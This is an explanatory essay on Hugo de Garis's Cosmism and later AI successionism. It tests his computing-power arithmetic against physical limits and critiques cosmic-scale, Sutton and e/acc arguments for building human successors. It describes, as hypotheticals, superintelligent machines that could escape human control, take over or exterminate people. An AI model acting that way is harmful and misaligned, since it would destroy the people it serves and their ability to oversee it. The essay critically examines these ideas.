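# Cosmism: the case for building superintelligent machines as humanity's successors, and the case against it

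## What is Cosmism, and where did it come from?

Cosmism is the view that humanity should build machines of godlike intelligence, even if those machines might later displace or destroy the human species. The Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis gave the word this meaning in an essay he wrote in 1989. He also described an opposing group, whom he later called Terrans, who would forbid such machines because of the danger to people. Since the 2010s, some AI researchers, technologists and philosophers have argued for a similar view under the name successionism.

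Two terms from AI research come up throughout the dispute. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and values its makers intend. People who work on alignment generally hope for an aligned superintelligence, with humans still alive and in charge. De Garis thought that hope was naive for machines sufficiently more intelligent than humans.

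### The four labels

De Garis calls the machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) defined it as highly intelligent and, in the limit, "ultra intelligent", meaning orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He accepted that engineers would make machines that show real intelligence and stay obedient, but he refused to call them artilects. By his definition, an artilect also runs "Darwinian experiments" on itself and keeps the changes that work, so humans can no longer understand or control it.

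De Garis (2001) drops that condition. His online book, *The Artilect War*, uses "artilect" as shorthand for a "godlike massively intelligent machine", trillions of trillions of times above the human level. Under the 1990 definition an obedient artilect is a contradiction in terms, so part of the case that artilects are dangerous is true by definition. Under the 2001 definition, someone has to show that a machine so intelligent could not be aligned. De Garis also uses the word loosely, and at one point in the book he imagines an artilect as a box in the corner of the living room, almost as intelligent as its owner. The word is more useful if kept for the extreme case. Every artilect would then be a superintelligence, but a machine that merely beat the best human experts at everything would fall far short of being an artilect.

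In the 1990 essay, a Cosmist is someone who favours giving artilects "freedom to evolve as they wish". De Garis chose the name because he expected advanced artilects to leave this "provincial little planet" for the cosmos. The book instead derives the name from the Cosmists' own outlook, which takes in the whole universe and treats one species on one planet as a small matter. Cosmists are committed to building artilects and accepting the risk, but they need not want anyone to die. In *The Artilect War*, a short 2008 conference paper with the same title as the book, de Garis says he used to ask lecture audiences whether humanity should build these machines, knowing that very advanced ones might choose to exterminate us; anyone who answers yes is a Cosmist.

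Terrans answer no. In the 1990 essay, de Garis calls them "Terras (or Terrestrialists)", people who want humans to remain dominant on Earth. The glossary of his 2001 book is more specific, defining them as seeking a total ban on artilects above a certain level of intelligence. A Terran could therefore accept a household robot if its intelligence were capped. Terrans reason that the risk of extermination is zero only if nobody ever builds an artilect above that level, and de Garis expected them to go to war over the issue.

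De Garis uses "Cyborg" to mean someone who wants to become an artilect by adding artificial parts to their own brain. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of any creature that is part human and part machine, which he notes includes a patient with a pacemaker. Cyborgs do not appear in the 1990 essay. The book's glossary treats them either as a third group or as a branch of the Cosmists, and by 2008 de Garis gives them a camp and arguments of their own. Some Cyborgs hope to remove the conflict, because if everyone became an artilect, no humans would be left to be threatened.

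De Garis thought this naive, because people would not all change at the same speed. He also doubted that the person would survive the change. In the book he imagines a mother who adds to her newborn's brain a computing device the size of a grain of sugar, with trillions of times the brain's capacity. This leaves about a trillionth of the child's mind for human thoughts, so in effect, he writes, she has "killed" her baby. He reasons the same way about himself. If he grew into an asteroid-sized artilect, the original "I" would be swamped, so he might as well build an artilect from scratch and regard it as his child.

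### A brain builder with doubts

De Garis set out the position in four main texts, and the argument changes little between them. He wrote the essay in May 1989, and the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* printed it in 1990. *AI Magazine* also ran a cover story of his in 1989 with "artilect" in the title. The nine-chapter online book followed in 2001, and ETC published an edition in 2005 with the subtitle *Cosmists vs. Terrans*. The 2008 paper condenses the argument into a few pages and cites only the 2005 book. The timetable did change. In 1989 de Garis thought humanity would face the decision in 20 to 50 years, but by 2001 he expected the crisis in the second half of the 21st century, after his own death.

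De Garis came to AI late. Born in Sydney in the late 1940s, he took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked for years in the computer industry, and went back to university in Brussels at 40 for a doctorate. The book describes how he evolved neural networks. He started with a network of 16 simulated neurons, each connected to all 16, which makes 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as 8 bits, so a row of 2,048 bits described the whole network. The computer generated 100 random rows, built the network each one described, let each network drive a pair of stick legs on the screen, and measured how far the legs walked. It then copied the best rows, flipping a few bits at random and swapping some sections between rows. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked quite well.

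In 1992 de Garis learned of chips whose wiring can be reset by sending them a string of bits. He realized he could evolve that string, and so breed circuits directly in the hardware at electronic speed. He called this evolvable hardware, and it grew into a research field with its own conferences. He then announced, at a laboratory in Kyoto, that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. The machine that the engineer Michael Korkin built for him could handle nearly 100 million. In 2008 de Garis was directing a four-year project in China, with a budget of 3 million yuan, to assemble a brain from 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010.

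None of this work came close to producing an artilect. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about a magazine interview with de Garis, Finney (1997) found the labels "rather confusing" and remarked that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". Still, the engineering helps explain the philosophy. When selection acts only on how well a circuit performs, the engineer never has to understand how the circuit works. De Garis calls this "complexity independence" in the book and considers it the method's great strength. In the 2008 paper, he presents the same property as an argument for the Terran side, since nobody could predict the behaviour of a mind built that way.

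De Garis was torn about this. For about ten years he presented both sides without choosing one, until friends accused him of hypocrisy and he sided with the Cosmists. In the book he describes himself as a Terran in public, because he is raising the alarm, and a Cosmist in private. He writes that he has a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asks whether his work makes him a monster too. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, calls him "fundamentally very pessimistic" about the future his own technology would bring, and in 2008 de Garis still described himself as highly ambivalent.

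He carried on because he thought that human-level AI was decades off, that useful robots would come first, and that humanity could decide about artilects once the machines threatened to overtake it. But elsewhere in the book he expects commercial and military momentum to make the work extremely hard to slow by the middle of the century, so humanity might decide too late to stop it.

De Garis openly admits that he chose the terms "Cosmist" and "Terran" because they favour the Cosmists, and adds that "there is power in labels". In the 1980s he had run a campaign for what he called men's liberation, coined a set of terms for it, and appeared in the media over 150 times. He says that period taught him how to push a new ideology. His labels are therefore an unreliable guide to the two positions. "Terran" suggests someone with no interest in space, but a person can love astronomy and still hold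 the Terran position, which is only that building superintelligent machines is an unacceptable gamble with everyone's life.

### Two other cosmisms

Russian cosmism is much older than de Garis's Cosmism, and its aim for human beings is nearly the opposite. Its founder, Nikolai Fyodorov (1828–1903), held that humanity's one common task was to master nature, abolish death, and use science to bring back to life everyone who had ever died. He saw even the deaths of past generations as a wrong that the living had to repair. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), who worked out much of the early theory of space flight, belonged to the same movement and expected humans to settle the Milky Way. De Garis shares the scale of the movement's ambitions and its religious feeling, but not Fyodorov's conviction that every person matters so much that the dead must be brought back.

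Goertzel used the word again in 2010, in *A Cosmist Manifesto*. According to Globaia's summary, he foresees humans merging with technology and minds spreading to the stars and re-engineering the universe. He also promises "an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind", partly by uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer. Because Goertzel offers people a voluntary change into something greater, he is a Cyborg in de Garis's scheme and hardly a Cosmist.

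The "C" in TESCREAL also refers to Cosmism in Goertzel's sense. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym for a cluster of beliefs common in Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the acronym, treats this Cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism, the belief that we should settle space and become, or create, many kinds of posthuman mind. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, traces the cluster partly to Russian cosmism. Current critics of the AI industry who mention "Cosmism" are therefore probably not writing about de Garis. From here on, Cosmism means de Garis's version.

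### Forerunners, and a newer name

The idea of machine successors is older than computers. In "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving faster than any animal and that humans would end up as their domestic stock. This was the first well-known statement of the forecast, and Butler drew a Terran conclusion from it, calling for war to the death against the machines. The physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), imagined people replacing their bodies with mechanical parts until little but the brain remained. He thought the species might split, with the altered branch in space and the old one left on Earth as a kind of zoo. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), presented intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, to whom we should be content to leave the future. De Garis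 similarly speaks of the artilect as his child. Finney noted the resemblance in 1997, but also that Moravec expected machines in space to leave Earth alone for a while, whereas de Garis expected violence much sooner, which was the main difference between them.

"Cosmist" never caught on widely in de Garis's sense. The current word is "successionist", and it is not clear who coined it. The view gained ground before that word caught on. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* dates its rise among technologists to the past decade. According to the article, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk in 2015 of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Page thought we should let digital minds take over, and Musk did not. The article credits a further push to effective accelerationism, a movement begun in 2022 that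 wants AI developed as fast as possible and claims support from physics. The newer label probably caught on because it describes the outcome directly and does not commit anyone to de Garis's predicted war or his astronomical numbers.

People use "successionism" for different claims. Vox, introducing a podcast, describes a movement that sees AI as humanity's "rightful successor", which is a moral claim. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include any ideology that frames replacement as some mix of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Under this definition, someone who only thinks replacement is unavoidable, and presents it as something other than a catastrophe, is also a successionist. Successiona goals can differ too. A reader commenting on the forum essay *Alignment and succession* points out that successionism need not mean maximising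 some quantity, such as intelligence, without limit, and that replacing every human with a copy of one existing chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, would also count. Some people whom others would call successionists reject the label and call themselves transhumanists, meaning that they want technology to improve human beings.

### Four things that might happen to humans

"Replace" and "succeed" cover at least four different outcomes, and people on both sides slide between them.

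Humans might die out even if nobody kills them. People could have fewer and fewer children over centuries while machines carried on, and each of the last humans could live a full life.

The risk in de Garis's question to his audiences is that artilects might exterminate people as pests or kill them as casually as we swat a mosquito. People could also kill each other in a war over whether to build the machines.

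Humans might survive but lose power. In the 2008 paper, de Garis asks what would become of us as the "Number 2 species". Bernal's zoo is a comfortable version of this outcome, but humans would stay comfortable only as long as their keepers allowed it.

Or humans might change into something else, as the Cyborgs and Goertzel want. The change could be gradual or sudden, and people could choose it themselves or have others choose it for them.

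De Garis himself conflates losing dominance with going extinct. He calls the dispute a question of "species dominance", which is about power, but defines the two parties by their attitude to extermination. In the 1990 essay, he says the Terras wish to remain dominant on this planet, and a few lines later writes that for them "the survival of humanity is at stake". These worries are separate, because a species can lose its dominance and survive, as most other large animals have done since humans arrived.

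The slide weakens arguments on both sides. Suppose someone defends succession by pointing out that parents make way for their children. That comparison might reconcile us to a slow handover of power, or to descendants who differ greatly from us, but it doesn't excuse killing the parents. Likewise, an opponent who hears "successionist" and replies only that mass murder is wrong hasn't answered anyone who hopes for a voluntary change with no deaths.

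Change is the hardest of the four to classify, because people who agree on every physical fact can still disagree about whether anyone has died. If every living person uploaded and no biological humans remained, then by Goertzel's account they would all have moved on to an indefinite lifespan. De Garis would say that everyone was dead if the new minds were as far above the old ones as an artilect is above us.

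## How far beyond human minds could such machines be?

De Garis claims that artilects would stand trillions of trillions of times above us. To get this figure, he estimates how many bits (0s and 1s) a brain processes each second, does the same for a machine built at the scale of atoms, and divides the machine's figure by the brain's. He then treats this ratio of speeds as a rough ratio of intelligence.

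### The multiplication

In his 2008 paper, de Garis puts the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion (10¹¹). Each connects to about 10,000 (10⁴) others, which makes 10¹⁵ connections, or synapses. Each synapse carries at most about 10 bits a second, so the whole brain handles at most 10¹⁶ bits a second.

To estimate the machine's capacity, de Garis extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, until a single atom stores one bit. A hand-held object would then hold about 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can flip between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object can make 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ flips a second. He writes 10⁴⁰ instead, and so gets a ratio of 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion.

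This slip cancels another one. In the 2001 book, de Garis estimates the number of atoms in an apple from Avogadro's number, 6 × 10²³, but that many water molecules weigh only 18 grams. A 150-gram apple is mostly water and contains about 1.5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so 10⁴⁰ is about right after all.

He also imagines artilects the size of asteroids, and here his two texts differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

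| Machine | Bits stored | Flips per second, as he gives them | Ratio to the brain, as he gives it | Ratio from his own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held (2008) | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Asteroid (2008) | not given | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ | 10³⁶ |
| Asteroid (2001, low) | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁵⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁹ |
| Larger artilect (2001, high) | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁶⁵ | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴⁹ |

A ball of rock with 10⁴⁰ atoms would be about 6 kilometres across, a plausible size for an asteroid. But 10⁵⁰ atoms is roughly the number in the Earth, and more than a thousand times the matter in the asteroid belt.

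Elsewhere in the book he makes a more careful estimate, which comes closer than his other figures to comparing minds. He allows a trillion bits to simulate each neuron and finds that the 10⁴⁰-atom asteroid has room for 10¹⁸ brains. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so those brains could do the thinking of 10²⁴ people. That is 15 orders of magnitude below the ratio of 10³⁹ for the same asteroid, because simulating a neuron takes far more bit flips than the number of signals the neuron sends.

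De Garis thinks all these figures are far too small, because a quantum computer with N bits can work on 2ᴺ states at once. This is misleading because, although the machine holds a combination of 2ᴺ states, reading it returns only N bits. Known quantum methods give large speedups only on certain kinds of problem. To find one item in an unsorted list, even the best possible quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of steps.

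### What physics allows

Physics sets a maximum speed for computation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derives it from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, so it can make at most 2E/πħ changes a second. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, however the designer divides the energy among the parts. To reach that rate, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

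He also calculates a figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stores a bit and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is 10⁴⁰ operations a second. The hand-held figure is therefore consistent with known physics, but only as an upper limit.

Getting there would take a long time even if Moore's law never stopped. Clark (2000), a mailing-list post, quotes the end of the *Nature* version of Lloyd's article, which estimates that computers starting at 10¹⁰ operations a second would reach the ultimate limit in 250 years. The article calls this extrapolation "highly unlikely". Reaching 10⁴⁰ from the same start would take 100 doublings, or 200 years at one doubling every two years. De Garis's timetable puts artilects in this century, which would require a doubling every year.

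### Heat

The more immediate obstacle is heat. Rolf Landauer showed in the 1960s that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A device that fits in one hand and makes 10⁴⁰ erasures a second would therefore give off at least about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, some 165 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, estimates that real computers typically give off around 10⁸ times the minimum. At that efficiency, the device would give off more than seven times the power of the Sun.

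De Garis knew this, and wrote that such circuits would explode. His solution is reversible computing, which erases nothing. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so you can't always work out the inputs from the output, and the lost information becomes heat. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information. The computer runs forward to the answer, copies it, and then runs backward to its starting state. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can work this way. De Garis concludes that reversible circuits give off no heat and that a computer made of them has "no limit to size".

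Neither conclusion holds for a machine anyone could build. Small disturbances knock the parts off course, and correcting the resulting errors erases information, which again produces heat. Earley quotes Bennett's example of a computer made of perfectly aimed billiard balls: turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions. If the hand-held device could get rid of a kilowatt of heat, about the output of a small electric heater, it could correct only one error in every 3 × 10¹⁶ flips, even if the flips themselves produced no heat.

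Reversible circuits also save energy by running slowly. FirstPrinciples quotes Earley's rule that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. De Garis instead wants bits to flip in a femtosecond, which is about 300,000 times as fast as the clock of a present-day processor.

The same rule limits how much computing a larger machine gains. If each part's heat output rises with the square of its speed, the total heat rises with the volume times the speed squared, and all of it has to leave through the surface. As the radius R grows, each part must therefore slow down in proportion to 1/√R, so the total computing rate grows as R^(5/2) instead of R³. For a conventional computer it grows only as R². Going from an apple to a 6-kilometre asteroid would slow each part by a factor of about 250, which hardly matters next to a ratio of 10³⁹, and the hard part is making the apple-sized device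 work at all.

Engineers have only just begun to build reversible chips. The most advanced effort in these reports is at Vaire Computing, a startup that Earley co-founded, so she has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the subject. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Vaire's Ice River test chip is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings energy back and forth like a pendulum. Fudzilla's *Ice River chip promises to recycle energy instead of frying it away* (2025) gives a saving of about 30% in lab tests. The company had earlier claimed 50%, according to Kahn's *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (2025). The two figures may describe different circuits. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* lists an energy-recovery factor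 of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the second factor means that a conventional adder uses 1.41 times as much energy, the saving is 29%.

To run de Garis's device on a kilowatt, engineers would have to cut the energy per operation by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁴, whereas Vaire's Ice River chip cut it by a factor of about 1.4. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described a promising component that needed further demonstrators, though Vaire says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

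Cooling doesn't solve the problem either. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that needs an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip, but it works at −269 °C. Landauer's minimum is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. However, even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to pump each joule of heat back out into the room, which cancels the gain.

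### One bit per atom by 2020

De Garis's most checkable forecast, that storage would reach one bit per atom by about 2020, failed by a wide margin. A two-terabyte microSD card, among the densest storage on sale in 2026, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in about a quarter of a gram. That is several hundred million atoms per bit, so storage density would have to double about 29 more times to reach one bit per atom.

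The obstacle is engineering, since Lloyd had already pointed to laboratory devices that stored bits on single atoms. But the doublings have slowed, at least for logic chips. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the company's 2021 design. If storage density also doubled every five years, it would reach one bit per atom around 2170.

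### From speed to intelligence

Suppose someone built the device. De Garis argues that it would be trillions of times more intelligent than us "if intelligence is correlated with processing speed", but a correlation isn't enough, because intelligence could rise very slowly with speed. A chess program that examines every possible continuation, with about 35 legal moves in each position, would see about 23 turns further ahead if it ran 10³⁶ times faster. It would play far better, but "10³⁶ times better" has no clear meaning. Other work, such as testing many designs at once, gains much more from speed, so there is no single conversion rate from speed to intelligence.

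Present-day hardware makes the same point. A leading AI chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision arithmetic operations a second, and the largest data centres of 2026 hold several hundred thousand chips. A cluster of 400,000 would perform 10²¹ operations a second, which is 100,000 times de Garis's figure for the brain. (The units differ, but one arithmetic operation involves many bit flips, so this probably understates the cluster.)

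His brain figure is very uncertain. It assumes that synapses signal at their maximum rate, which makes it too high, and that nothing else in a neuron matters, which may make it much too low. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10²¹. A large cluster can reach even 10²¹.

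So a shortage of computing power probably no longer explains what AI cannot do. But the cluster isn't 100,000 times as intelligent as a person. If the same chips held random numbers instead of a trained network, they would perform just as many operations a second and accomplish nothing. De Garis accepted a version of this in 2008, when he wrote that the top supercomputers were close to the brain's speed but "far from being intelligent by human standards".

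He thought neuroscience would supply what was missing. Molecule-sized robots would map the brain, and engineers would copy its principles and evolve the circuits. He expected the first "interestingly" intelligent machines after 2030. AI developers instead kept ordinary digital chips and trained neural networks on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting the connections to reduce errors in predicting the next word. They then trained the networks further on tasks and human feedback. This needed neither nanotechnology nor a theory of the brain, so capable systems arrived earlier than he expected, on hardware far from atomic scale.

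De Garis was right that engineers would build working systems they largely do not understand. But these systems start from human language and knowledge, whereas he pictured minds that evolved on their own and had almost nothing in common with us. People disagree about how much this helps, since a system can know a great deal about humans without caring about them.

By 2026, the strongest systems could solve some research-level mathematics problems and finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a working day. Their abilities were still uneven, and people chose the research goals and often had to step in on longer tasks. These abilities were well short of godlike, but they required about 10¹⁹ times less computing power than de Garis attributes to a hand-held artilect.

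Much of the case for succession doesn't depend on the larger number. Machines could take over most work and most decisions if they were only somewhat better than people, cheaper, and easy to copy. Speed alone would add a lot. By de Garis's arithmetic, a machine with human intelligence that thought a million times faster could finish a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. Counting operations can't settle whether such a machine's existence would be worth anything.

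The astronomical ratios matter for de Garis's awe and for his comparisons of humans with mosquitoes and rocks. Those comparisons assume a gap so large that an artilect could find nothing in us worth its attention. A machine ten or a hundred times as capable as our best scientists could still talk with us and understand what we wanted, and it might also be able to take control.

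## Do the size and history of the universe give us a reason to build successors?

De Garis uses astronomical scale to forecast what machines could do, and he also thinks the size and age of the universe give us a reason to build them. Others have since argued for building successors from the history of the cosmos and from the physics of heat. All of these arguments use claims about nature to support advice about what people should do. Most of the claims are roughly right, though the one about heat is shaky. The main problem is the step from the claims to the advice.

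### De Garis's first three arguments

In the 2001 book, de Garis lists the arguments for Cosmism from what he considers the strongest down. The "Big Picture" argument comes first:

1. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in a galaxy that is itself one of billions, and a human life is an instant compared with the age of the universe.
2. So humans have "zero significance on the cosmic scale".
3. An artilect could live for billions of years, leave the Earth, and discover things we couldn't understand even if it explained them. It could take part in the bigger picture.
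4. Therefore we should build artilects, even at the risk of human extinction.

To support the last step, de Garis asks whether human extinction would matter much from the galactic point of view, and answers that the universe "wouldn't give a damn". He also suspects that intelligent people will be more open to the argument, partly because he met so many curious university graduates in youth hostels when he was young. He admits this is a guess, and even if he is right, it wouldn't show that the argument is sound.

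Nearly every culture has had gods, so de Garis infers in his "Scientific Religion" argument that people have a deep craving for religion. Science has made traditional religious beliefs impossible for people like him to accept. He argues that building artilects would satisfy the craving without requiring unscientific beliefs, so Cosmism is worth adopting as a "scientist's religion". To convey the religious feeling, he imagines a 3D viewer that starts with a whole galaxy and zooms in to a planet, a couple having a picnic, the man's palm, and finally a quark.

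This plausibly explains why some scientists would find Cosmism attractive, but it is a weak reason to build anything dangerous. A craving is a reason to find an acceptable way to satisfy it, and astronomy might satisfy this one without risking anyone's life. Cosmism's compatibility with science is also little support for it, since many bad projects are compatible with science.

In "Building Artilect Gods", he argues that building artilects is worth a lifetime's devotion because they would be godlike and people could build them. He calculates that an asteroid-sized artilect could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives every second. It could also turn one chemical element into another and rebuild itself as its knowledge grew.

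This god lacks goodness. Jews, Christians and Muslims hold that God is good as well as powerful, and give that goodness as a reason for worship. De Garis's artilect has knowledge, power and a very long life, and he thinks it might exterminate us. An exploding star is also immensely powerful, but nobody owes it devotion. De Garis gets the figure of 10³⁰ lives by dividing one count of bit flips by another, so it is only another measure of speed. The lives would matter enormously if the machine actually lived them, with all their pleasures and griefs.

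### Size and importance

In his 1971 essay "The Absurd", the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why our lives would be any less absurd if we were big enough to fill the universe. He likewise argued that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd.

This is a serious problem for the Big Picture argument. An artilect 6 kilometres across would be about 3,500 times as tall as a person, but the observable universe is about 10²³ times as wide as the artilect. If smallness made humans worthless, it would make the artilect worthless too. But the couple's picnic doesn't get any worse when it is seen from farther away. De Garis could appeal instead to the artilect's long life, but he would then need to explain what makes that life worth living, because length alone doesn't.

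Nagel also reversed the argument from time. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then.

He thought instead that life can seem absurd because we can step back and see our pursuits as arbitrary, yet we go on caring about them. *Life Absurd?*, a later discussion of the essay, quotes his example of a mouse that becomes self-aware. The mouse would have to return to its "meagre yet frantic life", with doubts it couldn't answer and purposes it couldn't give up. On this account, greater intelligence wouldn't remove the absurdity, because an artilect could step back from its own projects at least as easily as we can and ask why it should bother to learn the secrets of the universe.

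Guy Kahane, in "Our Cosmic Insignificance" (2014), distinguishes a thing's value from its significance. A toothache is as bad in a large universe as in a small one. Significance depends on how a thing's value compares with the value of everything else, so empty space and lifeless rock don't reduce ours. If the only minds in the universe are on Earth, nearly everything of value is here, and losing it would be a cosmic catastrophe. If minds are common, our share of the total value is small, though each life is worth just as much.

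De Garis thinks it almost certain that a "zillion" civilisations have already built artilects, which ignore us as we ignore moss. If so, minds are common, and on Kahane's account the loss of humanity would be minor on a cosmic scale. But our own artilect would also be a minor addition, since machines billions of years old would already exist. Nobody has found any sign of these machines, but de Garis says we would be too stupid to recognise them, so failing to find them could not count against his claim.

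If we are alone, the stakes are higher in both directions. Machines that carried something valuable to other galaxies would be an immense gain, but machines that killed us and had no inner life might leave the universe with nothing of value. A Cosmist who took the cosmic view seriously would therefore want to be very sure which kind we were building.

### Sutton's four stages

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding its successes), argues from the universe's history instead of its size. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he counted four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed things. Plants and animals can replicate without understanding how they work. Designed minds would understand themselves, so they could change themselves faster and design further minds. Sutton thinks we should be proud of bringing about this transition.

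In *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case" we should embrace it with courage and pride. He called the outcome an "unalloyed good" in a 2025 lecture in Singapore, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). To conclude that we should welcome AI, he also needs the premise that later stages are better than earlier ones, or at least that this one is.

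Later stages of the universe aren't always better. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, long after the first designed minds appear, leaving a dark universe of cold remnants and black holes. Nobody feels proud of that stage. Sutton ends his list with designed minds because he finds them more interesting than dust. He may be right, but the order of the stages isn't evidence for it.

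Present-day AI also fits his scheme badly. Engineers can copy a trained network exactly, but they largely can't explain how it works, so by Sutton's own definition it resembles a replicator more than a designed thing. He could answer that engineers understand the learning method, and that later systems will understand themselves much better. The second claim may prove true, but the transition he describes hasn't happened yet.

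Sutton partly gives up the argument. He told Patel that we can see AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or see them as alien and be horrified, and that this "feels to me like a choice". If it is a choice, the four stages don't show that we should celebrate AIs. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't show this either, because the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

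Sutton then said that he was open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and he would want to know which kind he was getting. By the end, Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. That is a good principle, but it comes from concern for people, and no earlier stage of the universe was voluntary. He also accepted that succession could have "bad outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with its being an unalloyed good.

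Sutton asks us to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase to mean impartiality, the view that no individual's good counts for more than anyone else's. From Sidgwick's point of view, each of the eight billion people alive still counts, and so do artilects if they can be better or worse off.

### The physics behind effective accelerationism

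Proponents of effective accelerationism (e/acc) make a more ambitious argument, which they say is supported by equations. The physicist Guillaume Verdon set it out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, under the pen name Beff Jezos. The argument depends on the physical concepts of free energy, which is energy available to do work, and entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy and matter have spread out into disorder.

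1. Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more probable.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are ways of capturing free energy, and smarter systems do it better.
3. So the universe tends towards greater and smarter civilisations.
4. We should help it along by following the "will of the universe".

Verdon says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he thinks intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars.

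The physics comes from Jeremy England, then at MIT. He started from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999 for a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards. If it releases ten units of heat, in the natural unit for that temperature, the reverse process is about 22,000 times less probable (e¹⁰). This is where the word "exponentially" comes from. But we can't use Crooks's relation, which compares a process with its own reverse, to predict which of two different futures will happen.

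Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived a formula for that. Take a system driven by an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, and two states, A and B, that it might reach in a given time. Then, approximately:

ln (probability of A ÷ probability of B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that state. R is the chance of getting back to the start in the same time, which is higher when there are fewer barriers on the way. Ψ is the average heat released on the way there, divided by the temperature, and Φ is a correction that grows when the heat varies a lot from one path to another. All else equal, the system is more likely to end up in a state it reaches by reliably releasing a lot of heat. England calls this tendency dissipative adaptation.

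E/acc needs "everything else is equal" to hold for whole civilisations, and there is no reason to think it does. A state that releases more heat can still be improbable because it is hard to reach or because few arrangements of matter produce it. Perunov and colleagues themselves gave two reasons to doubt that an earlier form of the equation was useful. Calculating the chances of reversal requires so much detail that one might as well simulate the whole system, and extremely rare paths can dominate the averages. They then considered only the likely paths, which removes the second problem but not the first. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 paper in which England wrote that the idea should seem "too simple" to be true.

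*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the essay the commenter was discussing, accepts England's derivation and tests e/acc's use of it. Sunlight that falls on a tree becomes sugar and then heat, while sunlight that falls on bare soil heats it directly. Almost all the energy ends up as heat in either case. Plants do make some difference where they are darker than the ground, because less light bounces back into space, but black paint would have the same effect. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, and turns it into heat without any life.

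Verdon points out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass, but a bonfire of that mass produces more than either. On the largest scale, black holes produce by far the most entropy. The essay estimates that throwing a quantity of nutrients into an ordinary black hole would create more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however long the bacteria kept dividing. If the universe had a will to produce entropy, we would serve it better by falling into a black hole than by staying alive. England's assumptions also require an outside source of energy, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole doesn't have one.

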